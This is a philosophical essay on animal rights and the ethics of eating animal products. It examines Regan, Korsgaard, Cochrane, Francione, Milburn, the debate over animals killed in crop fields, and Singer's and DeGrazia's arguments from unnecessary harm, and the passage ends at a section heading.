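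Equal rights can rest on abilities that come in degrees, as Warren's view of people shows. She thought people have equal rights because they can listen to reason and so settle their conflicts peacefully, and that most people reason well enough for this even though some do it better than others. Regan could likewise say that a pig has enough of a mental life for equal rights. The real advantage of Warren's theory is that it gives weaker rights to every sentient animal, so a fish that just fails to qualify for the strongest rights still has some protection. Regan could do the same, since he never said that being a subject-of-a-life was the only source of moral status.

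Warren thought animals' rights were weaker than humans' because people can't reason with animals. A householder can't persuade rats to leave, so he may have to kill them. This explains why he may treat rats in ways he may not treat human trespassers, but it explains much less about how people may treat pigs, which aren't trespassing.

### Sheep, wolves and avalanches

Regan held that even if a sheep has a right not to be killed, justice doesn't require people to protect it from wolves. He thought that wolves can't violate rights and that justice requires people to help only the victims of injustice.

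Jamieson (1990), in *Rights, Justice, and Duties to Provide Assistance*, criticised this limit on the duty to help. According to the course notes *Jamieson (pp. 116-20) on Regan's Rights Theory*, he objected that people have a right to be rescued from avalanches, falling trees and grizzly bears, although none of these is a moral agent. If a hiker has a right to help against a bear but a sheep has no right to help against a wolf, the hiker has stronger rights than the sheep, which Regan denied.

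The limit creates problems even in cases involving only humans. *Innocent Threats and the Moral Problem of Carnivorous Animals* (2012) argues that Regan's theory sometimes implies a duty not to help someone in danger. Suppose a toddler picks up a loaded gun and is about to shoot a man, and a bystander can stop her only by breaking her arm. On this theory, the toddler can't violate the man's rights, but she has a right not to be harmed, so the bystander apparently has to let her shoot. That conclusion is wrong, and Regan himself didn't believe it.

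He would do better to accept that people sometimes owe help against dangers that are nobody's fault, and then to explain why wolves are a special case. One explanation is that wolves have to eat. A person who drives a bear away from a hiker saves a life with little harm to the bear, but somebody who protected every sheep and deer would starve the wolves, and the deer might then multiply until they starved too. Abbate describes a similar conflict involving Sophia, a captive lion who can't hunt because her circus owners removed her claws and canine teeth. She is certainly a victim of injustice, but her keepers can feed her only by giving her other animals. Abbate thinks that under certain conditions they may harm an animal to feed her, but that they may not raise animals for this purpose.

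None of this explains why a man standing next to a lamb shouldn't chase off a wolf that has plenty of other food. Perhaps he should. That conclusion is a bit odd, but it damages Regan's theory much less than a duty to abolish predators would. It also gives no support to farming, because breeding a lamb for slaughter is different from failing to save one from a wolf.

A sceptic about rights has to reject either step 1 of Regan's theory, by denying that anyone has the kind of value he describes, or step 7, by denying that this value makes it wrong to use someone for a greater good. In both cases she must either find another reason why the nephew shouldn't kill Aunt Bea or accept that he should. Someone who believes only in human rights can still say that Aunt Bea has rights, but he has to answer the species-overlap argument.

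### Why Kant thought animals were things

Korsgaard's lecture *Fellow Creatures* (2004), which shares its title with her later book, begins with a passage from Kant. In it, the first man tells a sheep that nature gave it a pelt for his use, not its own. Kant says that man then stopped seeing animals as fellow creatures and started seeing them as instruments.

Kant held this view because animals can't govern themselves by reason. A rational being can ask whether it should do what it feels like doing, and Kant thought this made it an end in itself, which nobody may use merely as a means. Korsgaard explains that to use someone merely as a means is to use her in a way she couldn't possibly consent to. A slave owner does this, but a passenger who pays a taxi driver doesn't. Kant thought beings that can't reason have only a relative value as means, and he called them things.

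According to *A direct Kantian duty to animals*, Kant opposed killing animals painfully, working them beyond their capacities, killing them for sport, and experimenting on them out of mere curiosity when there was another way to get the result. But he thought people owed this restraint to themselves, because cruelty hardens the person who inflicts it.

Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of fellow creatures*, calls this explanation incoherent because a man can be cruel to a dog only if dogs resemble people in whatever way makes cruelty possible, and then the usual objections to cruelty apply to what he does to the dog. "Incoherent" may be too strong. A man who regularly tortured lifelike dolls might also become callous without wronging the dolls. Kant could say that a dog is enough like a person for mistreating it to affect the man's character, but not enough for him to owe it anything. But unlike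 the doll, the dog is actually in pain, and Kant gives no good reason for ignoring that.

Sebo (2005), in *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Moral Duties to Animals*, points out that Kant's view also has problems when applied to humans. If reason is an end in itself and people's animal nature is not, much of what people do to each other also matters only indirectly. A toothache, for example, would matter only because it interferes with someone's plans, though most of what is wrong with it is that it hurts.

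Korsgaard thinks Kant had a better argument, which is that rational beings make moral laws together, for themselves and each other, and animals can't take part. But a law can protect someone who didn't help make it. A country's law against assault protects tourists, and assaulting them is just as wrong even though they can't vote there. So Kant showed at most that animals can't have duties, and he still needed a reason why nobody could have duties to them.

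### From one's own good to every creature's

Korsgaard's positive argument begins with what people take for granted whenever they pursue something. Sebo (2019) summarises her thesis as the claim that if you value anything at all, you must value all sentient beings as ends. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. When people pursue something, they take it to be worth pursuing, and they expect others to respect their pursuit of it.
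2. Many of the things they pursue, such as food, warmth and relief from pain, have no value apart from being good for somebody.
3. So people who pursue these things treat their own good as mattering absolutely, meaning that it gives everyone a reason to respect it.
4. Their good has this standing because they are creatures for whom things can be good or bad, and not because they can reason.
5. Animals are creatures of that kind too.
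6. So people must treat an animal's good as mattering absolutely.

Korsgaard says that people think of themselves as ends in an active sense, because their choices can place others under obligations, and in a passive sense, because their good is worth pursuing. Only rational beings can be ends in the active sense, but she thinks any creature with a good of its own can be an end in the passive sense. In an earlier statement, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she said that many of the concerns people demand respect for "spring from our animal nature, not from our rational nature".

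Unlike Regan, she doesn't need the species-overlap argument. She rejects it as an objection to Kant, because she thinks an infant is a rational being at an early stage of life, not a different kind of being. Someone who agrees with Cohen that babies belong to a rational kind could therefore still accept her case for animals.

An egoist would object to step 3. He thinks his toothache gives him a reason to go to the dentist, but he needn't think it gives anyone else a reason to do anything. He can admit that a pig's pain gives the pig a reason to avoid it and deny that it gives him any reason to act. Gewirth's argument had a similar gap.

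Korsgaard's argument is in a somewhat better position, because it starts from demands that people do make. If a stranger stands on the egoist's foot, the egoist thinks the stranger ought to move, rather than merely wanting him to. If asked why, the egoist will say that it hurts. If that is a good answer, it should be just as good when someone is standing on a dog's foot. The egoist can avoid this conclusion by giving up such complaints and treating the stranger as an obstacle, like a fallen branch. This is consistent, but very few people could live that way, and someone who did would have no basis for claiming rights of his own.

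A Kantian who wants to exclude animals would object to step 4 instead. He could say that the stranger should move because the person in pain is a rational being who has chosen to be free of it and can demand that others respect her choice. On this view, things like warmth and relief from pain have value because humans choose them, and a dog can't make the right sort of choice.

Suppose, though, that a woman knows an operation will leave her delirious and in pain for a day. She asks the nurses to relieve the pain even if she can't make choices by then. They could justify helping her by citing her earlier choice, but they would have almost the same reason to help if she had forgotten to ask, because she would be in just as much pain. The ability to choose seems to explain why they should listen to her if she refuses the drug, and the pain explains why they should offer it. If so, step 4 is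 right about pain, and the nurses' reason for helping her applies to a dog in the same state.

Death is a less clear case. Korsgaard thinks an animal's good is to function well as the kind of animal it is, and that this is essentially the same as its life, so killing a healthy animal takes away its good. She concludes that people shouldn't eat animals, even humanely farmed ones. Someone who thinks that only experiences can be good or bad for an animal could accept her whole argument about pain and still need another reason to object to a painless death.

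She concludes that we have obligations to animals, and she sometimes reserves the word "right" for claims that the law may enforce. But these obligations don't depend on any law, and she thinks we may not break them just because doing so would do more good overall. The animals' claims are therefore moral rights in the ordinary sense.

Another part of Korsgaard's theory makes these claims hard to trade off. She holds that value is "tethered", meaning that whatever is good must be good for someone and whatever is important must be important to someone. On this view, there is no neutral point of view from which people could matter more than dogs. She also denies that human lives are better than those of animals. For example, a dog's life isn't worse for lacking music, since a dog can't appreciate it. This makes the lifeboat case harder for her than for Regan, who relied on the claim that a person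 loses more by dying than a dog does.

Tethering also means that nobody can add up what is good for different creatures. If a surgeon killed one person and used his organs to save five, this would be good for each of the five and very bad for him, but there would be no total that was good for anyone. Many people will like this conclusion, but the same reasoning makes it hard to explain why a vet who can save either one dog or two hundred should save the two hundred. Korsgaard could say that each of the two hundred has a claim to help, but so does the one dog, and without some way of combining claims the vet might as well toss a coin.

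A utilitarian sceptic about rights should resist Korsgaard here. Singer already agrees that every sentient creature's good matters, so he can accept steps 1 to 6 and reject only the claim that one creature's good can't be added to another's. Animals would then matter for their own sake without having rights. A sceptic who also denies that animals matter for their own sake has to reject something more basic, by saying either that his own pain gives nobody else a reason to stop hurting him or that it does so only because he can reason.

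## Which rights animals would have and whether they require veganism

Regan and Korsgaard both concluded that people shouldn't kill animals for food. Someone could accept this and go on eating eggs, cheese and honey, so animals might have rights without anyone having to be vegan. It depends on what the rights are rights to and how much it takes to override them. (Whether a shopper does wrong by buying meat from an animal that is already dead is a further problem. Assume for now that people shouldn't buy what nobody should produce.)

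### Life, liberty and not being property

In *Animal Rights and Animal Experiments*, the British political theorist Alasdair Cochrane (2007) asks whether each interest an animal has is strong enough to put people under a duty, as Raz's account of rights requires. He thinks an interest is stronger if the good is worth more to the individual, and if memories, plans and the like connect the individual's mind now to its mind when the good arrives.

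Animals have a strong interest in not suffering, because pain is bad for them while it lasts, regardless of what they remember or plan. Their interest in staying alive is weaker. A pig that dies painlessly loses future pleasures, but it has no long-term projects and only loose mental ties to its future self. Cochrane concludes that this interest is still strong enough to support a right, because a baby's interest in living is weak in the same ways and nobody may kill a baby in an experiment. He was writing about medical research, but if a possible cure can't justify killing a pig, the pleasure of eating pork presumably can't either.

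Cochrane thinks liberty is different. If scientists drugged a woman in her sleep and performed a harmless experiment that she never found out about, they would still wrong her, because she has an interest in running her own life. A rabbit can make choices but can't reflect on its goals and adopt new ones, so he thinks it would lose nothing in the same experiment. He concludes that most animals have no general right against confinement or use, with great apes and whales as possible exceptions. He accepts that babies have no such right either, and points out that parents already dress them in outfits that don't benefit the baby.

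Cochrane's view may underrate what freedom does for an animal. A hen in a small, comfortable cage might not suffer, but she would miss out on the pleasure of scratching about outdoors, and Cochrane counts pleasant experiences as good for animals. She could therefore have a right to some freedom of movement, even if she has no interest in governing herself.

The animal rights Cochrane defends rule out slaughter but not every animal product. In a later book he allowed eggs and milk from animals that nobody kills or hurts, and suggested that farmers could keep animals for meat taken after they die naturally. By the same reasoning, honey would be acceptable if beekeepers could take it without harming any bees that can feel.

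Gary Francione, an American law professor, reaches a stricter conclusion from a single right. In an essay for The Philosopher, he argues that every sentient animal has a right not to be property. He reasons that an owner decides how much a dog's interests are worth, much as he decides how well to look after his phone, so the dog's interests never count as much as the owner's.

Francione thinks that sentience alone gives an animal an interest in staying alive. He imagines Fred, who has late-stage dementia and enjoys every second of his life without anticipating the next. Nobody may take Fred's organs. Sara, who also has dementia, can remember one minute back and plan one minute ahead. If Sara had a right to life and Fred didn't, the right would have to appear somewhere between one second and one minute, and Francione thinks any such point would be arbitrary. But the lack of a sharp line doesn't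 show there is no difference, since an interest in living could grow stronger gradually, as Cochrane believes. The wrongness of killing Fred is better evidence for Francione's view.

Francione rejects meat, eggs and milk, and honey too if bees are sentient, because farmers own the animals that these products come from. He wants people to stop breeding domesticated animals. A castaway with nothing else to eat might have an excuse for killing an animal, but Francione thinks the killing would still be wrong.

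This argument has a gap, because a right not to be property doesn't obviously stop anyone from eating the egg of a hen that nobody owns. Francione responds by condemning any use of animals "exclusively as resources". In *Animal Rights and Food*, Milburn (2016) describes Katherine Wayne's objection that carers sometimes "use" the disabled people who depend on them in ways that fully respect those people's rights. Francione could reply that these carers don't treat anyone exclusively as a resource, but the same is true of a family that looks after a hen for her whole life and eats some of her eggs.

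In their 2011 book *Zoopolis*, Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka add political rights that depend on how animals are related to human society. They think states should treat wild animals as sovereign over their own communities, and domesticated animals as citizens. Animals in between, such as city pigeons, would be "denizens", with some of the rights of residents. A cow could have a right to stay in the country, a share of its food, and a representative in the legislature, but not a vote. Cochrane objects that this unjustifiably favours domesticated animals over wild ones.

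Donaldson and Kymlicka would make domesticated animals citizens, so people could not slaughter them for meat, but the animals could contribute to their community. People could take some of a hen's eggs if she could incubate others, but could not sell them, since selling would encourage abuse. Milk is harder to justify. A cow gives milk only after having a calf, the calf needs much of it, and about half of all calves are males, which will never give milk but would be citizens for life. Bees don't fit the idea of citizenship well, but the nearest equivalent would be to take only the honey a hive can spare. Donaldson and Kymlicka give animals many more rights than Francione does, but they allow people to eat more animal products.

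### How much an animal's right weighs

These theories forbid killing a healthy pig for meat only if its right to life is strong enough. *Animal Rights* compares several views on how strong that right is by supposing that someone may kill one individual to save a million others like it.

On the equal weight view, every right to life has the same strength. Someone could therefore kill an ant to save a million people, but apparently not to save half a million, which is absurd. An absolutist also gives all rights equal weight, and would refuse to kill the ant however many people would die.

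On the proportional view, the strength of a right depends on the strength of the interest behind it. If a person's interest in living is a million times as strong as an ant's, someone may kill an ant to save one person, but may not kill a person to save fewer than a trillion ants. These verdicts are more believable, but they require a way to compare interests across species. Neuron counts and lifespans are obvious starting points, but some neurons affect welfare more than others, and an animal that perceives the world faster than people do might fit more experience into a year. Korsgaard would reject the comparison, since she denies that human lives are better than those of other animals.

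Kagan proposes that an animal's right may be weaker not only because the animal has less to lose, but also because it may have a lower moral status, for example because it is less autonomous, so that its losses count for less. Depending on the size of the discount, this might mean that nobody may kill a person to save fewer than a quintillion ants, or that people may kill ants for fun. Kagan finds it hard to believe that nobody may kill a mouse or a rabbit even to save hundreds of people. That does seem hard to believe, but the proportional view can explain why such a killing may be permissible without any discount for status, as long as a mouse has much less to lose than a person. Kagan's view also risks counting the same difference twice, since autonomy is one of the things that gives people more to lose. And it is unclear why autonomy should make a person's headache matter more than a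 dog's equally bad headache.

Robert Nozick considered a simpler formula, "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", though he wasn't sure it was right. It would let people sacrifice an animal whenever this did more good than harm, but never sacrifice a person for that reason. Babies are a problem for it, as for any theory that gives rights to all humans and to no animals. It also permits less farming than it might seem to, because a utilitarian still has to count everything the animal loses.

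An example with invented numbers shows how weak a right must be to permit farming. Suppose a steer provides 1,000 meals, and each gives someone one more unit of pleasure than a vegan meal would. The farmer kills the steer painlessly, but it loses years of life that would have been worth 5,000 units to it. Its right forbids the killing unless the benefit is at least ten times the loss, after any discount for the steer's moral status. According to Lamey (2007), in *Food Fight! Davis vs. Regan on the ethics of eating beef*, a chicken provides about 200 times less meat, so it yields five meals. Suppose the chicken loses 500 units by being killed.

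| Animal | Weight of its interests | Loss after discount | Benefit needed | Actual benefit | May the farmer kill it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer | Full | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 | No |
| Steer | One tenth | 500 | 5,000 | 1,000 | No |
| Steer | One hundredth | 50 | 500 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Chicken | One hundredth | 5 | 50 | 5 | No |

So someone can believe that a steer has a right to life and still think eating beef is permissible, if the discount is large enough. But a utilitarian who gave the steer's interests full weight but didn't grant it a right to life would forbid the killing, since 5,000 is more than 1,000 (unless a new calf made up for the loss). A heavily discounted right can therefore protect an animal less than equal consideration would. A meat-eater who relies on such a discount has to defend its size, not just say that animals matter less than people.

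### Foods that might respect rights

Even if animals have a strong right to life, some animal foods may not infringe it. Josh Milburn, a British philosopher and a vegan, thinks a state that respected animals' rights could permit several such foods. *Josh Milburn, Food, Justice, and Animals* (Delon, 2024) summarises the book in which Milburn argues for this. Milburn is a liberal, so he thinks the state shouldn't deprive people of foods and jobs they value unless justice requires it.

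He divides invertebrates by how likely they are to be sentient. Crabs and shrimps probably are, so he would give them the same protection as other sentient animals, including a right to life. Oysters, mussels and jellyfish probably aren't, so he would allow people to eat them. Insects fall in between, and he gives them only a right not to suffer, which would allow a farmer to kill crickets painlessly. This compromise is a little strange, because crickets need that right only if they can feel, and in that case they presumably have something to lose by dying too.

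Salzani and Weisberg (2025), in *Food for Thought*, think Milburn is too confident about which animals can feel, and suggest that an ideal society should avoid using any animals. Their caution is reasonable, given how long people underestimated what fish can feel. But if an oyster feels nothing, it is hard to see why being an animal should protect it when a mushroom gets no protection.

Milburn would also allow cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, and milk made by genetically modified microbes instead of cows. Donaldson and Kymlicka worry that growing animal flesh but not human flesh would reinforce the idea that animals are there to be eaten. Milburn answers partly by defending the eating of cultivated human flesh too, which would treat humans and animals alike. Cultivated meat also raises a more practical problem, because animals have to supply the cells. Milburn imagines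 donor animals living on farms as workers, with healthcare, time off and retirement. Farmers would take small biopsies, with pain relief where necessary, or collect cells from umbilical cords after births.

He thinks hens could be workers as well, on commercial farms that sold their eggs and never slaughtered the hens. Salzani and Weisberg object that the farmer would still dominate the hens, control their breeding to meet demand, and value them mainly for what they produced. They doubt that an animal can be both a worker and a product, and prefer sanctuaries, where animals don't have to produce anything.

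People would be eating the hen's eggs and not the hen, so she isn't quite the product. She can't agree to the arrangement or resign from it, but on the interest theory she might not need to if it was good for her. Salzani and Weisberg's point about profit is more worrying. A farm that respected its hens' rights would have to keep the cockerels that hatched alongside them and go on feeding hens that had stopped laying. Its eggs would be expensive, and the farmer could always save money by treating the birds a little worse. This is a good reason to prefer Donaldson and Kymlicka's version, in which nobody sells the eggs, though it would supply far fewer of them.

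Milburn doesn't use any of this to defend buying ordinary meat, eggs or milk. In 2016 he wrote that existing farms inflict so much suffering and death that anyone who believes in animal rights has to be vegan. He has since allowed a few exceptions. In *Let Them Eat Hake?* (2025), he replies to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who eats fish and worries that some people need a lot of protein but have trouble digesting beans and lentils. He suggests that they could eat plant-based meat, animals that aren't sentient, cultivated meat where it is available, or perhaps eggs from backyard hens. So if animals have a reasonably strong right to life, people today should eat a vegan or nearly vegan diet.

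### Animals that die in the fields

Growing vegetables also kills animals. Regan held that when every option harms someone innocent, people should choose the one that does the least harm. Steven Davis, a professor of animal science, argued in *The least harm principle may require that humans consume a diet containing large herbivores* (2003) that by this principle Regan ought to eat beef, because grazing cattle kills fewer animals than growing crops.

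He relied on a study of mice in English grain fields, where about 52 per cent died around harvest, and one of rats in Hawaiian sugar cane, where 77 per cent did. He settled on 60 per cent and assumed 25 animals per hectare, which gives 15 deaths per hectare a year. For pasture, where farmers use machines less, he guessed half as many. Using all 120 million hectares of United States cropland to grow plants for people would then kill 1.8 billion field animals a year. Turning half of it into pasture would reduce the total to 1.35 billion, or 1.424 billion including 74 million slaughtered cattle.

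But a hectare of pasture produces much less food than a hectare of crops. Matheny (2003), in *Least Harm*, pointed out that Davis should have compared the deaths needed to feed each person. According to Lamey, producing 1,000 kilograms of protein takes one hectare of soy and corn, 2.6 hectares of pasture for dairy cows, or ten hectares of pasture for beef cattle. An adult needs about 20 kilograms a year. Even if Davis was right about the deaths per hectare, producing that much protein would kill 0.3 field animals with crops, 0.39 with grass-fed dairy cows and 1.5 with grass-fed beef cattle.

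Davis probably overestimated the deaths per hectare. Sugar cane takes about two years to grow, so he should have halved the yearly death rate for the rats. Lamey also found that the combine harvester in the English study killed only one of 33 mice with radio collars. Owls and weasels apparently killed 17 others in the following week, because the harvest had removed the mice's cover. Lamey leaves these deaths out, since Regan thought owls couldn't violate anyone's rights. This understates the farmer's responsibility, because he removed the cover. But the owls would probably have eaten other animals if they hadn't caught these mice, so the harvest may not have increased the number of deaths by much.

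Michael Archer, an Australian scientist, gave a much higher estimate in The Conversation's *Ordering the vegetarian meal?*. He calculated that Australian grain farmers poison at least 100 mice per hectare a year, whereas grazing cattle kills only 2.2 animals for every 100 kilograms of protein. Bob Fischer and Andy Lamey examined this estimate in *Field Deaths in Plant Agriculture* (2018). Averaging it with Davis's would imply that American crops kill 7.3 billion animals a year, which they think is clearly too many. Archer assumed that every field has a plague of mice every four years, but plagues affect between 100,000 and 500,000 of Australia's 22 million hectares of grain each year. If farmers poison 400 mice on each affected hectare, as Archer supposed, the average across all grain land is between two and nine per hectare. Fischer and Lamey put it lower still, at 1.27. These figures make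 the death tolls of wheat and grazing beef much closer. Farmers also poison mice to protect pasture.

Nobody has a reliable total for the animals killed in growing crops. Excluding poisoning, Fischer and Lamey found studies documenting at most 31 deaths from farm machinery, 17 of them among the Hawaiian rats. Insects make any estimate even less certain, since there may be 200 million on a hectare. If one in a hundred belongs to a species that might be sentient, each such species has a one in ten chance of being sentient, and pesticides kill a tenth of these insects, then the expected number of sentient insects killed is 20,000 per hectare. These deaths don't help most meat-eaters defend their diet, because most farmed animals eat crops, and feeding them takes more crops than feeding people directly.

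Even if grass-fed beef did kill fewer animals than beans, the steer's death could still be more serious than that of a mouse killed in the bean field, under a theory that forbids using animals as resources. The farmer needs the steer's body, but he would get the same harvest if the field had never had a mouse in it. In this respect the mouse is like the dog in Regan's lifeboat. Davis thought the number of deaths would settle the matter, because "dead is dead", but people don't reason this way about humans. A government that builds a motorway can be sure that someone will die on it, but this is not like killing a patient for his organs.

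Philosophers often defend this kind of distinction with the doctrine of double effect, which permits only some of the harms that people foresee but don't intend. A farmer who knew that toddlers were asleep in his wheat couldn't justify driving a combine harvester over them by saying that he only wanted the grain. So if mice have a strong right to life, a farmer who kills them unintentionally would still need to show that people have to eat something and that he couldn't reasonably have avoided the deaths. Poisoning mice is harder to defend because the farmer means to kill them. *Animal Rights* suggests that killing insects to protect crops might count as self-defence when there is no other option, and the same could be true of mice if people would otherwise go hungry.

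Killing mice while growing crops may therefore infringe their rights without violating them, while slaughtering a steer for people with plenty of other food violates the steer's rights. But if farmers could spare the mice at a reasonable cost, they ought to. Milburn suggests growing more crops indoors, in vertical farms, so respecting animals' rights may require changes to vegetable farming that veganism alone doesn't.

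The distinction between intended and unintended deaths does not answer the philosopher Donald Bruckner's argument for eating roadkill. Bruckner points out that someone who finds a freshly killed deer by the road can eat it without supporting any harm, and will then need fewer vegetables, whose production does cause harm. If people should avoid supporting unnecessary harm to animals, they should apparently eat the deer. In a post for ShARC, the University of Sheffield's animal studies centre, Milburn says this may be the best argument against veganism he has read. Abbate replies to Bruckner that it would be better to feed the deer to cats, or to neighbours who aren't vegan. Milburn and Fischer argue that people should respect the corpses of animals who belonged to their community, but this applies better to a pig than to a wild deer.

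Very few people could live on roadkill, but many more could eat mussels. If mussels feel nothing and mice have rights, a vegan who eats beans instead of mussels may be infringing more rights, because growing beans can kill mice.

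## Arguments for veganism from unnecessary harm

Several philosophers have defended vegetarian or vegan diets without claiming that animals have rights. They argue that buying most animal products is wrong because farming hurts animals badly and most people could eat well without these products. If any of these arguments works, the case for veganism doesn't depend on animal rights.

### Singer's argument from equal consideration

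The best known of these arguments is Peter Singer's. In *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism*, Singer (1980) wrote that he was a vegetarian because he was a utilitarian. The only principle of equality he accepted was that the like interests of everyone an act affects should get the same weight. He didn't mean that everyone should be treated the same way, since a pig has no interest in voting. The same treatment can also hurt some more than others. *Against Animal Liberation* gives the example of a slap that would hurt a baby much more than a horse, because the horse has thicker skin. Persons may also be open to deeper psychological suffering than beings with simpler minds, according to the book chapter *Eating meat*. A prisoner can dread the next ten years, for example, which a caged hen probably can't do. For Singer, though, the pain in the hen's feet matters as much as a similar pain in the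 prisoner's.

Singer then compared what intensive farming does to animals with what people would lose by eating something else. He had called the pleasures of taste trivial, and Regan objected. Singer replied that what mattered was the difference in pleasure between a meal with meat and one without. He admitted that his case would be weaker if vegetarian food were uniformly awful. The philosopher Philip Devine had guessed that the recipes in Singer's book *Animal Liberation* were an essential part of its argument, and Singer agreed.

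DeGrazia (2009), in *Moral Vegetarianism from a Very Broad Basis*, describes a typical American battery hen of the time. The hen lays about 250 eggs a year in a wire cage too crowded for her to stretch her wings fully, and has had part of her beak cut off so that she does less damage when she pecks the others. Each egg therefore takes about a day and a half of her life. To defend eating one, a utilitarian would have to believe that the extra pleasure of eating it instead of beans on toast outweighs a day and a half in that cage. This is hard to believe if the hen's discomfort counts as much as a person's. Jan Narveson doubted that it does, and thought it "not so obvious" that the major interests of lesser beings outweigh people's minor ones. But even if her discomfort counted for only a tenth as much, the pleasure would still have to outweigh the equivalent of three and a half hours in the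 cage.

None of this depends on the hen having rights. Singer mentioned rights in *Animal Liberation*, but mostly when arguing against people who already believed in them. He said his other uses of the word were "a concession to popular rhetoric".

### Regan's complaint about the sums

Regan also thought people ought to be vegetarians, but he argued in 1980 that utilitarianism couldn't show it. By Singer's account, Regan's complaint was that nobody had done the necessary calculation. A utilitarian has to count the pleasure people get from eating animals and what would happen to everyone who makes a living raising them. The animals' suffering might outweigh all of this, but Regan said Singer had not even begun to show that it does.

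Singer admitted that he hadn't worked out the losses to farmers and their employees. But they would bear those losses only once, whereas the animals' suffering would continue for as long as the farms did. If factory farming is going to end someday anyway, keeping it going only postpones those losses. Singer also expected people to give up meat slowly enough for the industry to wind down over many years. He thought there would be gains too, such as more grain for hungry people and less pollution.

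This answer works well for jobs but less well for lost pleasure, because people who liked meat might miss it for the rest of their lives. Even this loss should shrink, though, since their grandchildren probably wouldn't miss a food they had never tasted. A more serious difficulty is that the balance of harms and benefits differs between foods. A steer provides much more meat than a chicken, so each meal of beef involves much less suffering, and a utilitarian may not get a clear answer about cattle that live fairly well.

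Regan suggested that Singer could avoid investigating consequences by appealing to animals' rights instead. *Animal Rights Theory and Utilitarianism* similarly argues that a theory of rights gives much more definite guidance about animals than Singer's utilitarianism. Singer thought Regan's suggestion was like telling a president that he needn't ask what a nuclear response would do, because resisting aggression is always legitimate. He also thought it was a mistake to choose a moral theory because it supports vegetarianism, since people should work from sound theories to practical judgments.

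Singer's theory is harder to apply if a shopper has to study the labour market before buying an egg. But someone who believes in animal rights also needs facts, such as which animals can feel and what happens to them on farms. And with battery eggs, the harms outweigh the benefits by so much that a rough estimate is enough.

### Two men called Fred

Many philosophers reject both Singer's and Regan's theories and conclude that they can keep eating meat until someone produces a better one. In *The Immorality of Eating Meat* (2000), Engel replied that every moral theory faces objections, so a rapist could use the same excuse. Engel tried to argue only from things his readers already believe. He listed sixteen such beliefs, including that it is wrong to cause an animal unnecessary pain, that it is worse to kill a conscious animal than a plant, and that even a minimally decent person would help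 to reduce unnecessary suffering if it took very little effort. He thought that a few of these were enough to condemn eating meat, so a reader who wanted to reject that conclusion would have to give up several beliefs. In a later paper, Engel argues similarly from moral principles he thinks everyone accepts.

Norcross (2004), in *Puppies, Pigs, and People*, tells the story of Fred, who loves chocolate but can hardly taste it after a car accident, because his body no longer makes a (fictional) hormone called cocoamone. Puppies make it if they suffer badly for long enough. So Fred keeps twenty-six puppies in small cages in his basement, mutilates them without anaesthetic and kills each one at six months. Each puppy gives him enough cocoamone for a week. He isn't a sadist and would gladly get the hormone another way. He says only that his life would be unacceptably impoverished without chocolate.

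Nobody accepts Fred's excuse, and Norcross can't find an important difference between him and someone who knowingly buys factory-farmed meat because it tastes good. Fred hurts the puppies himself, but he would be no better if he hired someone to do it. Puppies may be brighter and more loyal than chickens, but nobody would excuse Fred if he chose especially stupid and disloyal puppies. The puppies' suffering is also Fred's means of getting the hormone, whereas on a farm suffering is a side effect of keeping costs down. Norcross therefore changes the story so that Fred gets the hormone by pouring drain cleaner down the puppies' throats and their pain plays no part in producing it, which hardly improves his conduct.

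Francione and Anna Charlton, in an essay for The Philosophical Salon, also use a character called Fred, who hurts and kills animals in his basement because he enjoys it. This comparison is less useful because people who eat bacon don't usually enjoy the thought of pigs in pain, so they can say that this Fred disgusts them because he is sadistic. They can't say that about the Fred who only wants to taste chocolate. Gunkel, in *Pleasures of the Flesh*, prefers real practices to invented ones, and compares eating animal products with dogfighting and with sex with animals. Most people think someone shouldn't buy a ticket to a dogfight, even if he only wants to be entertained and doesn't want any dog to get hurt.

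Other versions of the argument don't rely on a central story. Michael Huemer argues in *Dialogues on Ethical Vegetarianism* (2019) that it is wrong to cause an enormous amount of something bad for a minor good, and also wrong to pay others to do it. Dan Hooley and Nathan Nobis, in *A Moral Argument for Veganism* (2016), start from the principle that a practice is wrong if it causes serious harm without adequate justification, and they count harm to people as well as animals.

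A meat-eater might accept the comparison with Fred and conclude that Fred does nothing wrong, because eating meat isn't wrong. Norcross imagines a Texan who is so sure that supporting factory farming is fine that he concludes torturing puppies for taste must be fine too, which hardly anyone believes. A writer for the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, draws the milder conclusion that it isn't wrong to eat dogs, since it isn't wrong to eat cows and chickens. But someone could agree that eating dogs is no worse than eating cows and still object to what Fred does to his puppies while they are alive.

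It is more plausible that meat-eaters are less to blame than Fred. In *Meat Eating and Responsibility*, Abbate argues that they act from ingrained habits and under social pressure, while a puppy torturer goes against the customs of everyone around him. She thinks this partly excuses them, but it doesn't make what they do right, and she says they should feel remorse about it.

### DeGrazia's version

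DeGrazia gives the most careful statement of what these arguments need. His reasoning comes down to six steps:

1. Sentient animals matter at least a little for their own sake.
2. So it is wrong to cause them extensive, unnecessary harm.
3. Factory farms cause animals extensive harm in producing meat, eggs and milk.
4. This harm is unnecessary, because most people in rich countries don't need these products for their life or health.
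5. People should make every reasonable effort not to pay for practices that cause extensive, unnecessary harm.
6. So most people in rich countries should make every reasonable effort not to buy meat, eggs or milk from factory farms.

DeGrazia considers this conclusion established beyond reasonable doubt. He thinks, less confidently, that it extends to traditional family farms. (A shopper may object to step 5 that her own purchases make no difference. Assume for now that this doesn't excuse her.)

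The first step is a much weaker claim than Singer's principle. Someone who thinks a hen's pain counts for a hundredth as much as a person's could still accept the first step. DeGrazia supports it with the example of a pigeon shoot held every year from 1934 to 1998 in Hegins, Pennsylvania. The organisers released some 5,000 birds from traps. Most of the birds hit did not die at once, and some participants finished off the wounded by stamping on them or pulling off their heads. DeGrazia thinks that this wronged the pigeons, whatever its effect on people, and that pointless cruelty would be wrong even if the person doing it knew he was the last one on Earth.

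Timothy Hsiao's *In Defense of Eating Meat* (2015) rejects the first step. Hsiao accepts that animals feel pain and that pain is bad for them, but he thinks their pain has no moral importance of its own, because only beings with a rational nature have moral status. He includes humans who can't reason because he thinks they have this nature too, so his view faces much the same objections as Cohen's. He also has trouble explaining why Fred acts wrongly. He can say that cruelty shows a bad character, but he has argued in another paper that industrial farming isn't cruel. If the reason is that farmers don't hurt animals for the sake of hurting them, then the Fred who likes chocolate isn't cruel either. Hsiao could answer that food is a serious purpose and chocolate a frivolous one, but a person with plenty of other food who buys chicken for the flavour has much the same purpose as Fred.

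### What "unnecessary" means

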